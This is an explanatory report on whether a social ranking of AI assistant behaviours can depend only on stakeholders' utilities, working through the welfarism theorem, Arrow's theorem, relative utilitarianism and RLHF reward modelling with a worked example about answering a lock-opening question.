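# Can a social ranking of AI behaviour depend only on stakeholders' utilities?

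## What a social ranking based on utilities is

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine several people's preferences or interests into one ranking of the options they face. Borda and Condorcet worked on it in the eighteenth century as a theory of voting, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. The same problem comes up for AI models because people disagree about how a model should behave, and most of them use a model whose defaults someone else chose. Any procedure for choosing those defaults ranks the possible behaviours on everyone's behalf. One old idea is that such a ranking should depend only on utilities, which means that each person is assigned a number for each option and the options are ranked using only these numbers.

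Suppose a user is locked out and asks an AI assistant how to open a common door lock without a key, which is risky to explain. The assistant can refuse (A), answer with a warning (B) or answer in full (C). The stakeholders are the user, a bystander who has the same lock on her door, and the operator, who runs the service and has no preference among the three responses. For now, the numbers below represent levels of well-being on a scale that all three people share.

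| Outcome | User | Bystander | Operator | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| B: answer with a warning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| C: answer in full | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

Someone who ranks by the sum of utilities puts C first, then B, then A. Moving from B to C lowers the bystander's utility by 2 and raises the user's by 3, so a utilitarian prefers C. Someone who ranks by the minimum, the utility of whoever is worst off, puts B first and ties A and C. Both consider only utilities, but they disagree about whether the assistant should answer in full. So the claim that a social ranking should depend only on utilities doesn't determine which ranking to use.

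The example is invented, but people do disagree in this way. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found that people disagree outright about how strict a model's guardrails should be, and that they define even seemingly shared values, such as truthfulness, in conflicting ways. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a series of value-laden prompts. On average, they agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same responses by OpenAI's written rules. Disagreements with the model clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledged that, for some of the disagreements among participants, no single default will satisfy everyone.

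### The parts of the framework

The rows of the table are *outcomes*, the things to rank. Here they are responses to one prompt, but they could also be whole policies on how a model behaves in deployment. The people at the head of the columns are the *stakeholders*. A column, such as the user's 1, 3, 6, is that person's *utility function*, which assigns one number to each outcome. A row, such as (6, 1, 3), is an outcome's *utility vector*, which has one number for each stakeholder. The three columns together make up a *profile*. *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* (d’Aspremont and Gevers, 2001) also pictures a profile as a matrix of outcomes by people.

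An *ordering* is a ranking that compares every pair and is transitive, meaning that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. An ordering can include ties, so "C, then B, then A" and "B first, with A and C tied" are both orderings.

A *social welfare functional* is a rule that takes a profile and returns a social ordering of the outcomes. The economist Amartya Sen introduced the concept in 1970. Ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities and ranking them by the minimum utility are both such rules, but the definition also admits some very unattractive ones. d’Aspremont and Gevers give the example of an imposed rule, which returns the same social ordering whatever the profile. An assistant would be following an imposed rule if its maker had decided in advance that refusing always ranks above answering. A dictatorial rule ranks one outcome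 above another whenever one particular person, say the user, strictly prefers it, whatever the utilities of everyone else.

The *domain* of a rule is the set of profiles for which it must give an answer. It is *unrestricted* when it contains every possible profile, which in the example means any nine real numbers. That includes a profile in which full instructions make the bystander much better off and the user much worse off. The rule must give an answer for that profile even if nobody expects to meet such people.

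A rule satisfies *Pareto indifference* if it ranks two outcomes as socially tied whenever every stakeholder has the same utility in both. If a fourth response, D, differs from B only in putting the warning at the end, and its utility vector is also (3, 3, 3), then B and D must tie, even if company tradition favours putting warnings first. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, point out that the condition stops tradition or an outside party from imposing a social preference. It requires little else, since it applies only when every stakeholder's utilities are equal.

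*Independence* requires that the social ranking of two outcomes depend only on the stakeholders' utilities for those two. For example, if a second profile has the same utilities for B and C as the table for every stakeholder, but different utilities for A, the social ranking of B and C must be the same in both profiles.

The sum and the minimum pass this test, but relative utilitarianism fails it. This rule rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome counts 0 and their best counts 1, then adds them. With the table's numbers, the user contributes 0, 0.4 and 1 to A, B and C, and the bystander contributes 1, 0.67 and 0. The operator is indifferent, so does not affect the ranking. B wins with a total of 1.07, against 1 each for A and C. If the bystander's utility for a refusal rises from 4 to 7 and nothing else changes, her contribution to B falls to 0.33, because B now lies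 lower within her range, and B's total drops to 0.73. C now beats B, although nobody's utility for B or C has changed.

### Rankings as input, or utilities as input

In Arrow's framework, a rule's input contains no utility numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the input as one preference ordering per person, with no information about how strongly anyone prefers anything or how one person's preferences compare with another's. In the assistant's case, the user ranks C over B over A, the bystander ranks A over B over C, and the operator ranks all three equally. Because the user's and bystander's orderings are opposites, the standard voting methods can't separate the outcomes. Majority voting produces a tie on every pair, and so does the Borda count, which gives an outcome points for each rival that a person ranks below it. The input leaves out the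 fact that the utilitarian relied on, which is that the user gains more from C than the bystander loses.

The missing information can lead to a result worse than a tie. d’Aspremont and Gevers imagine three selfish people dividing a cake. In every available division, the first person gets less than a third and the other two split the rest equally. The Borda count and majority voting both favour the division that gives the first person least, because the other two prefer it. A rule that used the sizes of the slices could rank that division lower, but a rule that uses only people's rankings has no information about who is poor.

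Arrow's theorem applies to rules that take only people's rankings of outcomes. If there are more than two outcomes, no such rule can do all of the following: handle every possible profile of rankings, always return an ordering, respect unanimous strict preferences, satisfy Arrow's version of independence (in which only people's rankings of the two outcomes count) and avoid having a dictator. Sen's social welfare functionals instead take utility functions, which contain more information than the rankings they determine. This allows rules that rank outcomes by the sum or the minimum of people's utilities, provided that some comparisons between different people's utilities are meaningful.

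Which input is right depends partly on what the ranking is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Arrow's restriction may be plausible for voting, where officials often cannot get more than a ranking from voters, and that richer information may be justified when a planner wants to judge how well people fare. d'Aspremont and Gevers similarly distinguish political decisions, which must accept preferences as they are, from the judgements of an ethical observer, who can weigh and filter them. They place between the two the public official whose job, in a phrase they take from the economist Abram Bergson, is to implement other citizens' values. A developer that surveys the public about its model's behaviour is in much the same position, because it wants to judge what would be best for people but has data that look more like votes.

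### Two readings of "a single ordering"

The phrase "a single social ordering" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity causes a good deal of confusion.

A social ranking based on utilities can mean a single social ranking of outcomes for one population. For example, given three people and their utilities, the ranking might put an assistant's possible responses in the order C, B, A. Every social welfare functional produces such a ranking by definition.

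The other reading is far more demanding. It asks for one ordering of *utility vectors* that serves every population. Such an ordering is a *social welfare ordering*. It compares lists of numbers directly, for instance by placing (6, 1, 3) above (3, 3, 3), without regard to which outcomes the lists came from or what else was in the profile. In symbols, write $R_U$ for the social ranking that the rule assigns to profile $U$ (read "is at least as good as"), $U(x)$ for the utility vector of outcome $x$, and $R^*$ for the social welfare ordering. The requirement is that for every profile $U$ in the domain and all outcomes $x$ and $y$,

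$$x \, R_U \, y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad U(x) \, R^* \, U(y).$$

$R^*$ has no subscript because the same ranking applies even when the people change. A rule with this property is *welfarist* in the formal sense, and the welfarism theorem gives conditions that guarantee the property. This report examines whether to accept those conditions for rankings of AI behaviour.

Relative utilitarianism shows that the two readings differ. For each population, it orders A, B and C using only utilities. But it ranks (3, 3, 3) above (6, 1, 3) with the original table and below it once the bystander likes refusals more, and no single ordering of utility vectors can do both. Morreau and Weymark state the general point in two theorems. Pareto indifference alone is equivalent to each profile having its own ordering of utility vectors, which may differ from one profile to the next. On an unrestricted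 domain, adding independence forces these orderings to be pieces of the same ordering.

A developer who accepts the demanding reading, and ranks answering in full above answering with a warning because (6, 1, 3) beats (3, 3, 3), must rank every other pair of options with those two vectors the same way. This applies whether the options concern locks, medical advice or political satire, and it applies to other groups of stakeholders too.

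### What the numbers measure

So far the numbers have stood for well-being. They could instead stand for strength of preference, and the two can differ. The user may badly want the full instructions, then break an expensive lock with them and end up no better off. A person on another continent may care intensely that assistants never help burglars, although no answer to this user will affect her life. If utility is well-being, all her entries are equal, so she has no effect on the ranking. If utility is strength of preference, she counts, perhaps for more than the user does.

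The formal theory does not specify which of these is meant. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's survey, the individual numbers may represent a person's preferences (self-interested, altruistic or antisocial), their welfare, or even the observer's own assessment of how well an outcome provides them with basic goods or opportunities. For this reason, d'Aspremont and Gevers prefer the neutral term "evaluation function" to "utility function". Their earlier paper, *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), describes a person's utility function as "seen through the planner's eyes". In the survey, they describe a preparatory stage, before the theory is applied, in which the observer settles on a list of comparable utility functions, and they warn that other people may not agree with the list. There is also no agreement about what well-being is. Morreau and Weymark mention pleasure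 and other mental states, the satisfaction of preferences, and lists of objective goods as rival accounts.

Numbers collected from people about model behaviour nearly always measure preference. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI dataset built on the same survey of about 1,000 people, is a clear example. Participants ranked responses and also rated criteria for them, such as citing evidence or staying neutral, on a scale from −10 to 10. The sign shows whether the participant thinks the model should meet the criterion or avoid it, and the size shows how much the participant cares. The prompts came from a hypothetical user, so participants were judging conversations they had no part in, and it would be hard to justify reading their ratings as measures of their own well-being.

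### From people's answers to a reward model

Developers mostly ask annotators for comparisons rather than numbers. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes ratings of a single response from 1 to 5, thumbs up or down, and graded comparisons in which the annotator indicates how much better one response is. An early Anthropic project used eight grades but reduced them to a plain choice before training. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, almost everyone still trains on pairs labelled "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps the ratings separately. These labels omit anything the annotator reported about strength of preference.

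Another approach is to ask people about principles instead of responses. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers gathered preferences from about 1,000 members of the public on Polis, a platform for online deliberation, turned them into a written "constitution" and trained a model to follow it. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this constitution had 75 principles and overlapped by about half with the one that Anthropic, the developer, had written earlier. People's answers seem to depend on how the question is asked. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), factuality ranked only tenth when participants scored 20 principles one at a time, but it was an important factor when people chose between whole constitutions.

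Pairwise choices become a training signal through a *reward model*, a function trained on human judgements that gives each response a single score. The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that response $y$ beats response $y'$ on prompt $x$ a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

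Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means that the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Only differences count, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Training runs the formula backwards: it looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, it does this by minimising the sum, over all recorded comparisons, of

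$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one that the annotator rejected. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some newer methods, including the one in *CDRRM* (2026), score responses against a written list of criteria for each prompt, but they still learn from chosen and rejected pairs.

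A reward score combines the choices of everyone who contributed data, so it belongs with the social ranking, which is the framework's output. It resembles a utility because it gives each response one number and higher is better, but it is not any stakeholder's utility. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators disagree fundamentally, rather than just making random errors about a shared standard, fitting a reward model is already a form of preference aggregation. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that the usual pipeline settles such disagreement only implicitly.

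In the example of the assistant and the lock, suppose the user, the bystander and the operator each compare every pair of responses equally often. The user and the bystander always pick the response they prefer, and the operator tosses a coin. Each response in a pair is then chosen half the time, so a reward model with the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores gives A, B and C the same score. The sum of utilities would rank C first, and the minimum would rank B first.

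## The case for a single ordering: the welfarism theorem

The sum and the minimum rank the assistant's three responses differently, but each applies one fixed ordering of utility vectors to every population. Many reasonable-looking rules have no such fixed ordering. Suppose the developer likes warnings, so it ranks responses by the sum of utilities plus a 2-point bonus for any response that includes a warning. With the numbers in the table, B scores 11 with the bonus and C scores 10 without it, so the assistant gives B. The bonus changes the ranking only when the totals are close. Even so, the welfarism theorem implies that a rule like this must break at least one of a few general conditions that have nothing to do with warnings.

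### The statement

Take a fixed group of at least two stakeholders, at least three outcomes, and a social welfare functional with an unrestricted domain. The following properties are then equivalent, so a rule that has one of them has them all:

1. Pareto indifference and independence both hold.
2. Strong neutrality holds.
3. The rule is welfarist: one social welfare ordering $R^*$ fixes its ranking for every profile.

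Morreau and Weymark add that there is only one such $R^*$ for each rule.

*Strong neutrality* concerns a pair of outcomes $x$ and $y$ in a profile $U$ and a pair $x'$ and $y'$ in a profile $V$, where the two pairs may overlap or coincide. If $U(x) = V(x')$ and $U(y) = V(y')$, it requires that $x \, R_U \, y$ if and only if $x' \, R_V \, y'$. Independence requires this only when the outcomes are the same in both profiles ($x = x'$ and $y = y'$). Strong neutrality also covers outcomes with different names and descriptions, so the ranking of two outcomes can depend only on their utilities.

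For example, in a second town the warning might list the brands of lock that the method opens. The list helps the user but harms the bystander, whose lock is on it, so B has the utility vector (6, 1, 3) and C has (3, 3, 3). These are the vectors from the original table with the two responses swapped. A strongly neutral rule that ranks B above C in the first town must rank C above B in the second, but the rule with the bonus ranks B above C in both.

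The theorem emerged from several papers in the late 1970s. d'Aspremont and Gevers's 1977 paper contains the core of the argument, although it assumes a stronger Pareto condition than Pareto indifference. Morreau and Weymark attribute the equivalence with strong neutrality to Sen's *On Weights and Measures* (1977), and the equivalence with a single ordering to a 1979 paper by Peter Hammond. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call the result implicit in d'Aspremont and Gevers's paper and explicit in Hammond's. In *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*, Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004) point out that both of those papers' proofs miss some cases, and describe Sen's proof as complete but less concise. They also note that d'Aspremont and Gevers never used the extra strength of their Pareto condition.

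### Replacing one outcome by another

The proof repeats a single step, which replaces one outcome in a pair with another that has the same utility vector. Suppose that in profile $U$ outcome $x$ has utility vector $u$ and outcome $y$ has $v$, and let $z$ be a third outcome. The step shows that in every profile where $z$ has $u$ and $y$ has $v$, $z$ must be ranked against $y$ exactly as $x$ is in $U$.

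We build a new profile in which $x$ and $y$ keep their vectors from $U$ and $z$ also has the vector $u$. The rule applies to this profile because its domain is unrestricted. By independence, the rule ranks $x$ and $y$ as it did in $U$. By Pareto indifference, $x$ and $z$ tie. By transitivity, $z$ then ranks against $y$ just as $x$ does. By independence again, the rule ranks $z$ and $y$ the same way in every other profile that gives them the same two vectors.

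In the lock example, suppose a rule ranks B above C in the original table, as the rule with the bonus does. Refusing (A) can serve as the stand-in. The table below starts with the original profile, $U$, and ends with the second town, $V$, where the vector for A is arbitrary. The three profiles in between are used only in the proof.

| Profile | A: refuse | B: answer with a warning | C: answer in full | What follows |
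|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | (1, 4, 3) | (3, 3, 3) | (6, 1, 3) | B is above C, by assumption |
| 1 | (6, 1, 3) | (3, 3, 3) | (6, 1, 3) | B is above C, and C ties with A, so B is above A |
| 2 | (6, 1, 3) | (3, 3, 3) | (3, 3, 3) | B is above A, and B ties with C, so C is above A |
| 3 | (6, 1, 3) | (6, 1, 3) | (3, 3, 3) | C is above A, and A ties with B, so C is above B |
| $V$ | (2, 5, 3) | (6, 1, 3) | (3, 3, 3) | C is above B |

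Each step from one row to the next uses independence. From $U$ to profile 1, for instance, the vectors of B and C don't change, so their ranking can't change. The "so" in each middle row uses Pareto indifference and transitivity. By the last row, the rule has to rank C above B, which still places (3, 3, 3) above (6, 1, 3) but no longer favours warnings.

This conclusion does not hold for the rule with the bonus, because that rule violates Pareto indifference. In profile 2, it ranks B above C although each stakeholder gets the same utility from both. The conclusion also does not hold for relative utilitarianism, because it violates independence. It ranks B above C in $U$ but ties them in profile 1.

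The general proof has the same shape. The version here follows d'Aspremont and Gevers's survey. Suppose that $U(x) = V(x') = u$ and $U(y) = V(y') = v$. If $x$ and $y$ are the same outcome, or $x'$ and $y'$ are, then $u = v$ and Pareto indifference makes both pairs tie, so there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise choose an outcome $z$ that differs from both $y$ and $y'$, which is possible because there are at least three outcomes. Then build three profiles:

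- In profile 1, $x$ and $z$ have the vector $u$, and $y$ has $v$.
- In profile 2, $z$ has $u$, and $y$ and $y'$ have $v$.
- In profile 3, $z$ and $x'$ have $u$, and $y'$ has $v$.

Each of the three relies on the unrestricted domain, because the rule must rank the outcomes in all of them. Writing $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ for the resulting social rankings gives the chain

$$x R_U y \iff x R_1 y \iff z R_1 y \iff z R_2 y \iff z R_2 y' \iff z R_3 y' \iff x' R_3 y' \iff x' R_V y'.$$

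Steps that change the profile use independence, and steps that change an outcome use Pareto indifference and transitivity. Connecting the two ends of the chain gives strong neutrality.

The choice of stand-in is easy to get wrong. According to Bordes and colleagues, the proof in d'Aspremont's *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (1985) needs a small correction so that $z$ always differs from both $y$ and $y'$. The proof of strong neutrality in *Multi-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2004) begins with a profile in which $x$ has the vector $u$ and $y'$ has $v$. No such profile exists if $x$ and $y'$ are the same outcome and $u$ and $v$ differ, as in the swap of B and C. The theorem still holds because the chain above covers that case.

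The proof also depends on which utility profiles the domain includes. In the original table, no two responses have the same utility vector, so Pareto indifference doesn't restrict how to rank them. It restricts the ranking only in the constructed profiles. In Profile 1, a locked-out user is exactly as well off with a refusal as with full instructions, and a refusal is as bad for a bystander as an answer that exposes her lock. Someone who thinks such people are impossible has a reason to object to the proof's first step. Bordes and colleagues describe some smaller domains to which the theorem extends, but these must still contain enough free triples (sets of three outcomes to which the stakeholders could have assigned any utilities).

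### From neutrality to an ordering

To define $R^*$ for two utility vectors $u$ and $v$, we pick a profile and two outcomes $x$ and $y$ such that $x$ has the vector $u$ and $y$ has $v$. We say that $u \, R^* \, v$ if the rule ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ in that profile. This is well defined because, under strong neutrality, every such choice of profile and outcomes gives the same ranking.

Showing that $R^*$ is an ordering uses the unrestricted domain twice more. $R^*$ compares every pair of vectors because every pair occurs in some profile, where the rule has to rank the outcomes. For transitivity, suppose the rule ranks (6, 1, 3) above (3, 3, 3) in a question about locks and (3, 3, 3) above (2, 2, 7) in a question about medicine. These rankings come from different profiles, but the domain also contains a profile in which three outcomes have these three vectors. The social ranking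 for that profile is transitive, so (6, 1, 3) must be above (2, 2, 7).

The converse is easier to prove and holds on any domain. If a single ordering of utility vectors determines every social ranking, then two outcomes with the same vector must tie, which is Pareto indifference. The ranking of two outcomes also cannot depend on the utilities for a third, which is independence.

The theorem is false when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the assistant can only answer with a warning or in full, and the developer patches its rule so that the bonus for warnings applies unless the two utility vectors are identical. The patched rule satisfies Pareto indifference, and it satisfies independence because there are no other outcomes to ignore, yet it still favours warnings. With refusals as a third outcome, the patched rule no longer always produces an ordering. In profile 2, it ranks B above A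 by 11 to 10 and A above C by 10 to 9, but ties B and C.

### Why accept the conditions?

The main argument for Pareto indifference comes from the philosopher Robert Goodin. If one outcome is socially better than another, Goodin suggests, it should be better for at least one person. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, take this as the basic intuition behind welfarism, and warn that without it a society may end up recommending "empty gestures" that benefit nobody and may harm some people. Pareto indifference follows quickly. If everyone is equally well off with B and C, as in profile 2, then neither is better for anyone, so neither can be socially better. Since an ordering has to compare them, they tie. (This last step depends on requiring the social ranking to compare every pair. Someone who allows outcomes to be incomparable could agree with Goodin and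 still reject Pareto indifference.)

Goodin's principle is hard to deny when the utilities measure everything that matters to how well a person's life goes. Blackorby and colleagues say that their conditions would be much less appealing without such a comprehensive account of well-being, and they note that preferences can rest on incomplete information. That is a serious limitation when the utilities come from a survey about model behaviour. Suppose that participants are indifferent between an answer with a warning and the same answer without it, because none of them knows that the method can damage the lock. They report equal utilities for the two answers, but the warning would still benefit someone, so it isn't an empty gesture. The argument supports Pareto indifference for well-being, and it carries over to reported preferences only if they are a good proxy for well-being.

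d'Aspremont and Gevers give a practical argument for independence, which is that without some principle of this kind, the exact definition of the set of outcomes would always be a problem. The problem would be severe for a language model, which could write an enormous number of different responses to any prompt. A developer who accepts independence can compare B with C without deciding which other responses belong in the set.

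Blackorby and colleagues offer a more principled reason for independence, which is that it makes a rule consistent across profiles. This seems less decisive, because relative utilitarianism is also consistent in one sense: it applies the same formula to every profile. That formula treats each person's best and worst outcomes as relevant, so calling it inconsistent assumes that they aren't.

On an unrestricted domain with at least four outcomes, independence can't be relaxed by letting a few other outcomes count. Suppose we require only that the utilities for any three outcomes determine the ranking of those three. D'Aspremont and Gevers, building on earlier work by Blau, show that this condition implies independence, even though it appears to let the ranking of B and C depend on the utilities for A. Let $U$ and $V$ be profiles that agree on B and C, and let D be the response with the warning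 at the end. Build a profile $W$ that agrees with $U$ on A, B and C, and with $V$ on B, C and D. The condition forces $W$ to rank B and C as $U$ does, and also as $V$ does, so B and C are ranked the same way under $U$ and $V$. The same holds if we replace three with any larger number short of the full list, so a rule that violates independence can't satisfy any of these weaker conditions either.

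The case for the unrestricted domain is mostly about method. d'Aspremont concedes that this domain can look unreasonable in a specific problem. If the outcomes are ways of dividing a fixed income, for instance, it is odd to include people who are worse off the more they receive. He replies that the theory is meant for any set of outcomes, so it can't exclude a profile in advance. In *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, Blackorby and colleagues add that the profiles serve to investigate a rule's properties, and that "unlikely" ones are useful for this. People often test principles in the same way, by asking what they would imply in a strange case. This reason is weaker for someone who only wants to rank an assistant's responses for its actual users, and who may not care how the rule would treat people who couldn't exist.

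Some theorists in the field claim less for the theorem. d'Aspremont writes that the main justification for strong neutrality is "practical". A single ordering of utility vectors is much easier to study than a rule that assigns a ranking to every possible profile, and most later results in the field rely on this simplification. Sen, who proved the equivalence with strong neutrality, describes conditions of this type as ways of making certain information "inadmissible". On this view the theorem is also useful to critics of welfarism, because it identifies the conditions they have to dispute. Anyone who keeps the unrestricted domain but wants the assistant's ranking to reflect something besides utilities has to give up Pareto indifference or independence.

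### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that there is a single ordering of utility vectors, but it doesn't help to choose one. Every ordering of utility vectors, however strange, yields a rule that satisfies Pareto indifference and independence. These are some of the possibilities for the lock example:

| Ordering of utility vectors | Ranking of the responses | Treats people equally? |
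|---|---|---|
| Larger sum is better | C, then B, then A | Yes |
| Larger minimum is better | B, then A and C tied | Yes |
| Leximin | B, then C, then A | Yes |
| Larger maximum is better | C, then A, then B | Yes |
| Sum with the bystander counted twice | A and B tied, then C | No |
| User's utility only | C, then B, then A | No |
| Smaller sum is better | A, then B, then C | Yes |

Leximin, a refinement of the minimum, first compares the worst-off people. If they are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. A and C both leave one person at 1 and another at 3, but the best-off person has 4 in A and 6 in C, so leximin ranks C above A.

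The last row shows that the theorem's conditions are weak enough to allow a rule that treats utility as bad. Excluding such a rule requires a further condition such as weak Pareto, under which one outcome is socially better than another if every stakeholder has higher utility in the first.

Equal treatment needs its own condition, *anonymity*, which requires the social ranking to stay the same if stakeholders trade utility functions, as when the user and the bystander swap columns in the table. Counting the bystander twice violates anonymity. Blackorby and colleagues observe that a rule can be welfarist without being impartial, for instance if it gives extra weight to someone who works hard.

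Combined with the theorem, anonymity implies that rearranging the numbers in a utility vector never makes it better or worse. Suppose that $x$ has the vector (6, 1, 3) and $y$ has (1, 6, 3), and that a rule ranks $x$ above $y$. If the user and the bystander trade utility functions, $x$ has (1, 6, 3) and $y$ has (6, 1, 3). Anonymity requires the rule to still rank $x$ above $y$. It therefore ranks (6, 1, 3) above (1, 6, 3) in one profile and below it in the other, which contradicts the single ordering, so the two vectors must tie.

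Anonymity alone does not require comparing one person's utility with another's, and even majority voting satisfies it. But once there is a single ordering of utility vectors, anonymity makes a 6 for the user count exactly as much as a 6 for the bystander, which makes sense only if the two numbers mean the same thing.

Blackorby and Bossert compare several further conditions, which rule out some of the leading candidates. *Strong Pareto* requires that an outcome be socially better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The minimum fails this condition because it ties (3, 3, 3) with (3, 3, 9). Leximin passes, but it isn't continuous, so a tiny change in utilities can reverse a ranking that was not close to a tie. It prefers (1, 9, 9) to (1, 1, 1), but if everyone in the second vector gains a millionth of a point, it prefers the second. The sum satisfies both strong Pareto and continuity.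 These conditions don't settle the argument between a utilitarian and someone who gives priority to the worst off, because they may disagree about whether continuity is worth having.

### Letting other considerations break ties

A developer might accept that utilities come first and still want company tradition to decide between B and D, which have the same utility vector. Pareto indifference rules this out. In 1980, the economist Kevin Roberts showed what remains without that condition. He kept the unrestricted domain and independence, but replaced Pareto indifference with weak Pareto and a continuity condition.

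The result, known as weak welfarism, is a one-way version of the original theorem. As Bordes and colleagues state it, there is a continuous function $W$ that assigns a number to each utility vector, gives a higher number whenever everyone's utility is higher, and satisfies

$$W(U(x)) > W(U(y)) \implies x \text{ is socially better than } y \text{ in profile } U.$$

The converse does not hold. If $W$ assigns two outcomes the same number, the rule may tie them or rank either one above the other, even for reasons unrelated to utility. For example, a rule that ranks by the sum of utilities and breaks ties by tradition can rank B above D. Leximin is another example, with the minimum utility as its $W$. A and C have the same minimum, so leximin ranks them using the rest of their utility vectors.

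This leaves very little room for other considerations. If every stakeholder's utility for D rises by 0.01, then $W$ ranks D above B and tradition no longer matters. The 2-point bonus for warnings is still excluded because it violates weak Pareto. It would rank an answer with a warning above one without, even if the answer without were better by 0.1 for each of the three stakeholders. Under Roberts's conditions, the developer's liking for warnings can break a tie but can't outweigh even a small gain for everyone.

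Roberts's original continuity condition was too weak to guarantee a continuous $W$. It required that, for any profile and any small margin, there be another profile with the same social ranking in which every utility is lower by less than the margin. In 1999, Hammond found an ordering for two people that satisfies all of Roberts's conditions but has no continuous $W$. It ranks all vectors of the form $(-t, 2t)$, with $t$ positive, equally. As $t$ shrinks, these vectors get arbitrarily close to $(0, 0)$, but $(0, 0)$ still ranks well below them, with other vectors in between, and a continuous function can't reproduce that drop.

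Hammond's repair, *pairwise continuity*, applies to one strict ranking at a time. For any margin $e$, there must be a smaller loss $e'$, the same for every profile and every pair of outcomes, that meets the following condition. If the rule ranks $x$ above $y$ in one profile, it must also do so in at least one other profile where everyone's utility for $x$ has fallen by more than $e'$ and nobody's utility for $y$ has fallen by as much as $e$. The theorem holds when this condition replaces the original one. Many rules satisfy it, including those, such as the sum or the minimum, whose social ranking never changes when the same constant is added to all utilities. For these rules, lowering every utility by the same amount, between $e'$ and $e$, gives the required profile.

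A stronger continuity condition rules out even the tie-breaking. Suppose that tradition ranks B above D when both have the vector (3, 3, 3). If everyone's utility for D rises by any positive amount, however small, weak Pareto requires D to rank above B. But when the increase is exactly zero, B ranks above D. The stronger condition forbids this jump, so B and D must tie. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, on an unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and this stronger form of continuity together imply Pareto indifference. With independence, this restores the full theorem.

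## The case for ranking within one actual population

The proof of the welfarism theorem relies on utility profiles that may never occur. A planner who knows the utilities of an assistant's users and their neighbours could regard those profiles as irrelevant and ask only for a ranking of outcomes under the actual profile.

The economist Paul Samuelson defended this view for decades. In the theory that he and Bergson developed, an observer ranks economic outcomes while respecting individual preferences. Samuelson thought Arrow's theorem didn't threaten this theory, because Arrow's rules have to handle many profiles, or combinations of individual rankings. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, reconstruct the dispute and quote his illustration. With three people and three outcomes, there are 2,197 possible profiles, since each person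 has 13 possible orderings if ties are allowed. Bergson's theory needs only one of these profiles, though it "could be any one."

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Anonymous Single-Profile Welfarism*, give a more philosophical reason. If an outcome is a complete history of the world, it includes how well off each person is, so a history in which people had different utilities would be a different outcome. Only one profile is then possible, and we could vary it only by treating outcomes as mere labels. This argument seems weaker if the outcomes are an assistant's responses, because the same text can help one user and harm another.

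### One ordering for each profile

Within one profile, welfarism needs very little. Let $U(X)$ be the set of utility vectors that the outcomes have in profile $U$. According to a theorem that Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark, in *A Welfarist Proof of Arrow's Theorem*, published in 1990, Pareto indifference holds if and only if each profile has an ordering $R^*_U$ of $U(X)$ such that, for all outcomes $x$ and $y$,

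$$x \, R_U \, y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad U(x) \, R^*_U \, U(y).$$

Unlike the ordering in the full theorem, $R^*_U$ may change whenever the profile $U$ does, and it ranks only the utility vectors that some outcome attains in that profile.

As in the full theorem, the proof compares two utility vectors by picking an outcome with each vector and checking how the rule ranks those outcomes. Within one profile, it doesn't matter which outcomes we pick, because outcomes with the same vector tie, and by transitivity, swapping tied outcomes doesn't change the ranking. The ordering of vectors is complete and transitive because the ranking of outcomes is.

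No step of the proof uses a second profile, so the theorem doesn't need independence and, as Morreau and Weymark note, holds on any domain. It doesn't need three outcomes either. The full theorem failed for the patched rule that favoured warnings when there were only two responses, but that rule still has an ordering of utility vectors in each profile. So does relative utilitarianism, although its ordering of (3, 3, 3) and (6, 1, 3) reverses when the bystander comes to like refusals more.

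### How little this excludes

Because these assumptions are so weak, the conclusion may be nearly empty. Pareto indifference applies only when two outcomes have the same utility for every stakeholder, which rarely happens in even a small group. If ten people rate responses on a seven-point scale, there are $7^{10}$, or 282,475,249, possible combinations of ratings. If all of these were equally likely and the ten people rated 1,000 responses, the chance that any two responses would receive the same rating from every person is about 1 in 565.

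Real ratings bunch together, so ties would be more common than that. If all ten people used only the top two points of the scale, there would be 1,024 possible vectors. But many of these ties would come from rounding. Someone who gives two responses a 6 may still slightly prefer one of them, and a finer scale would break the tie.

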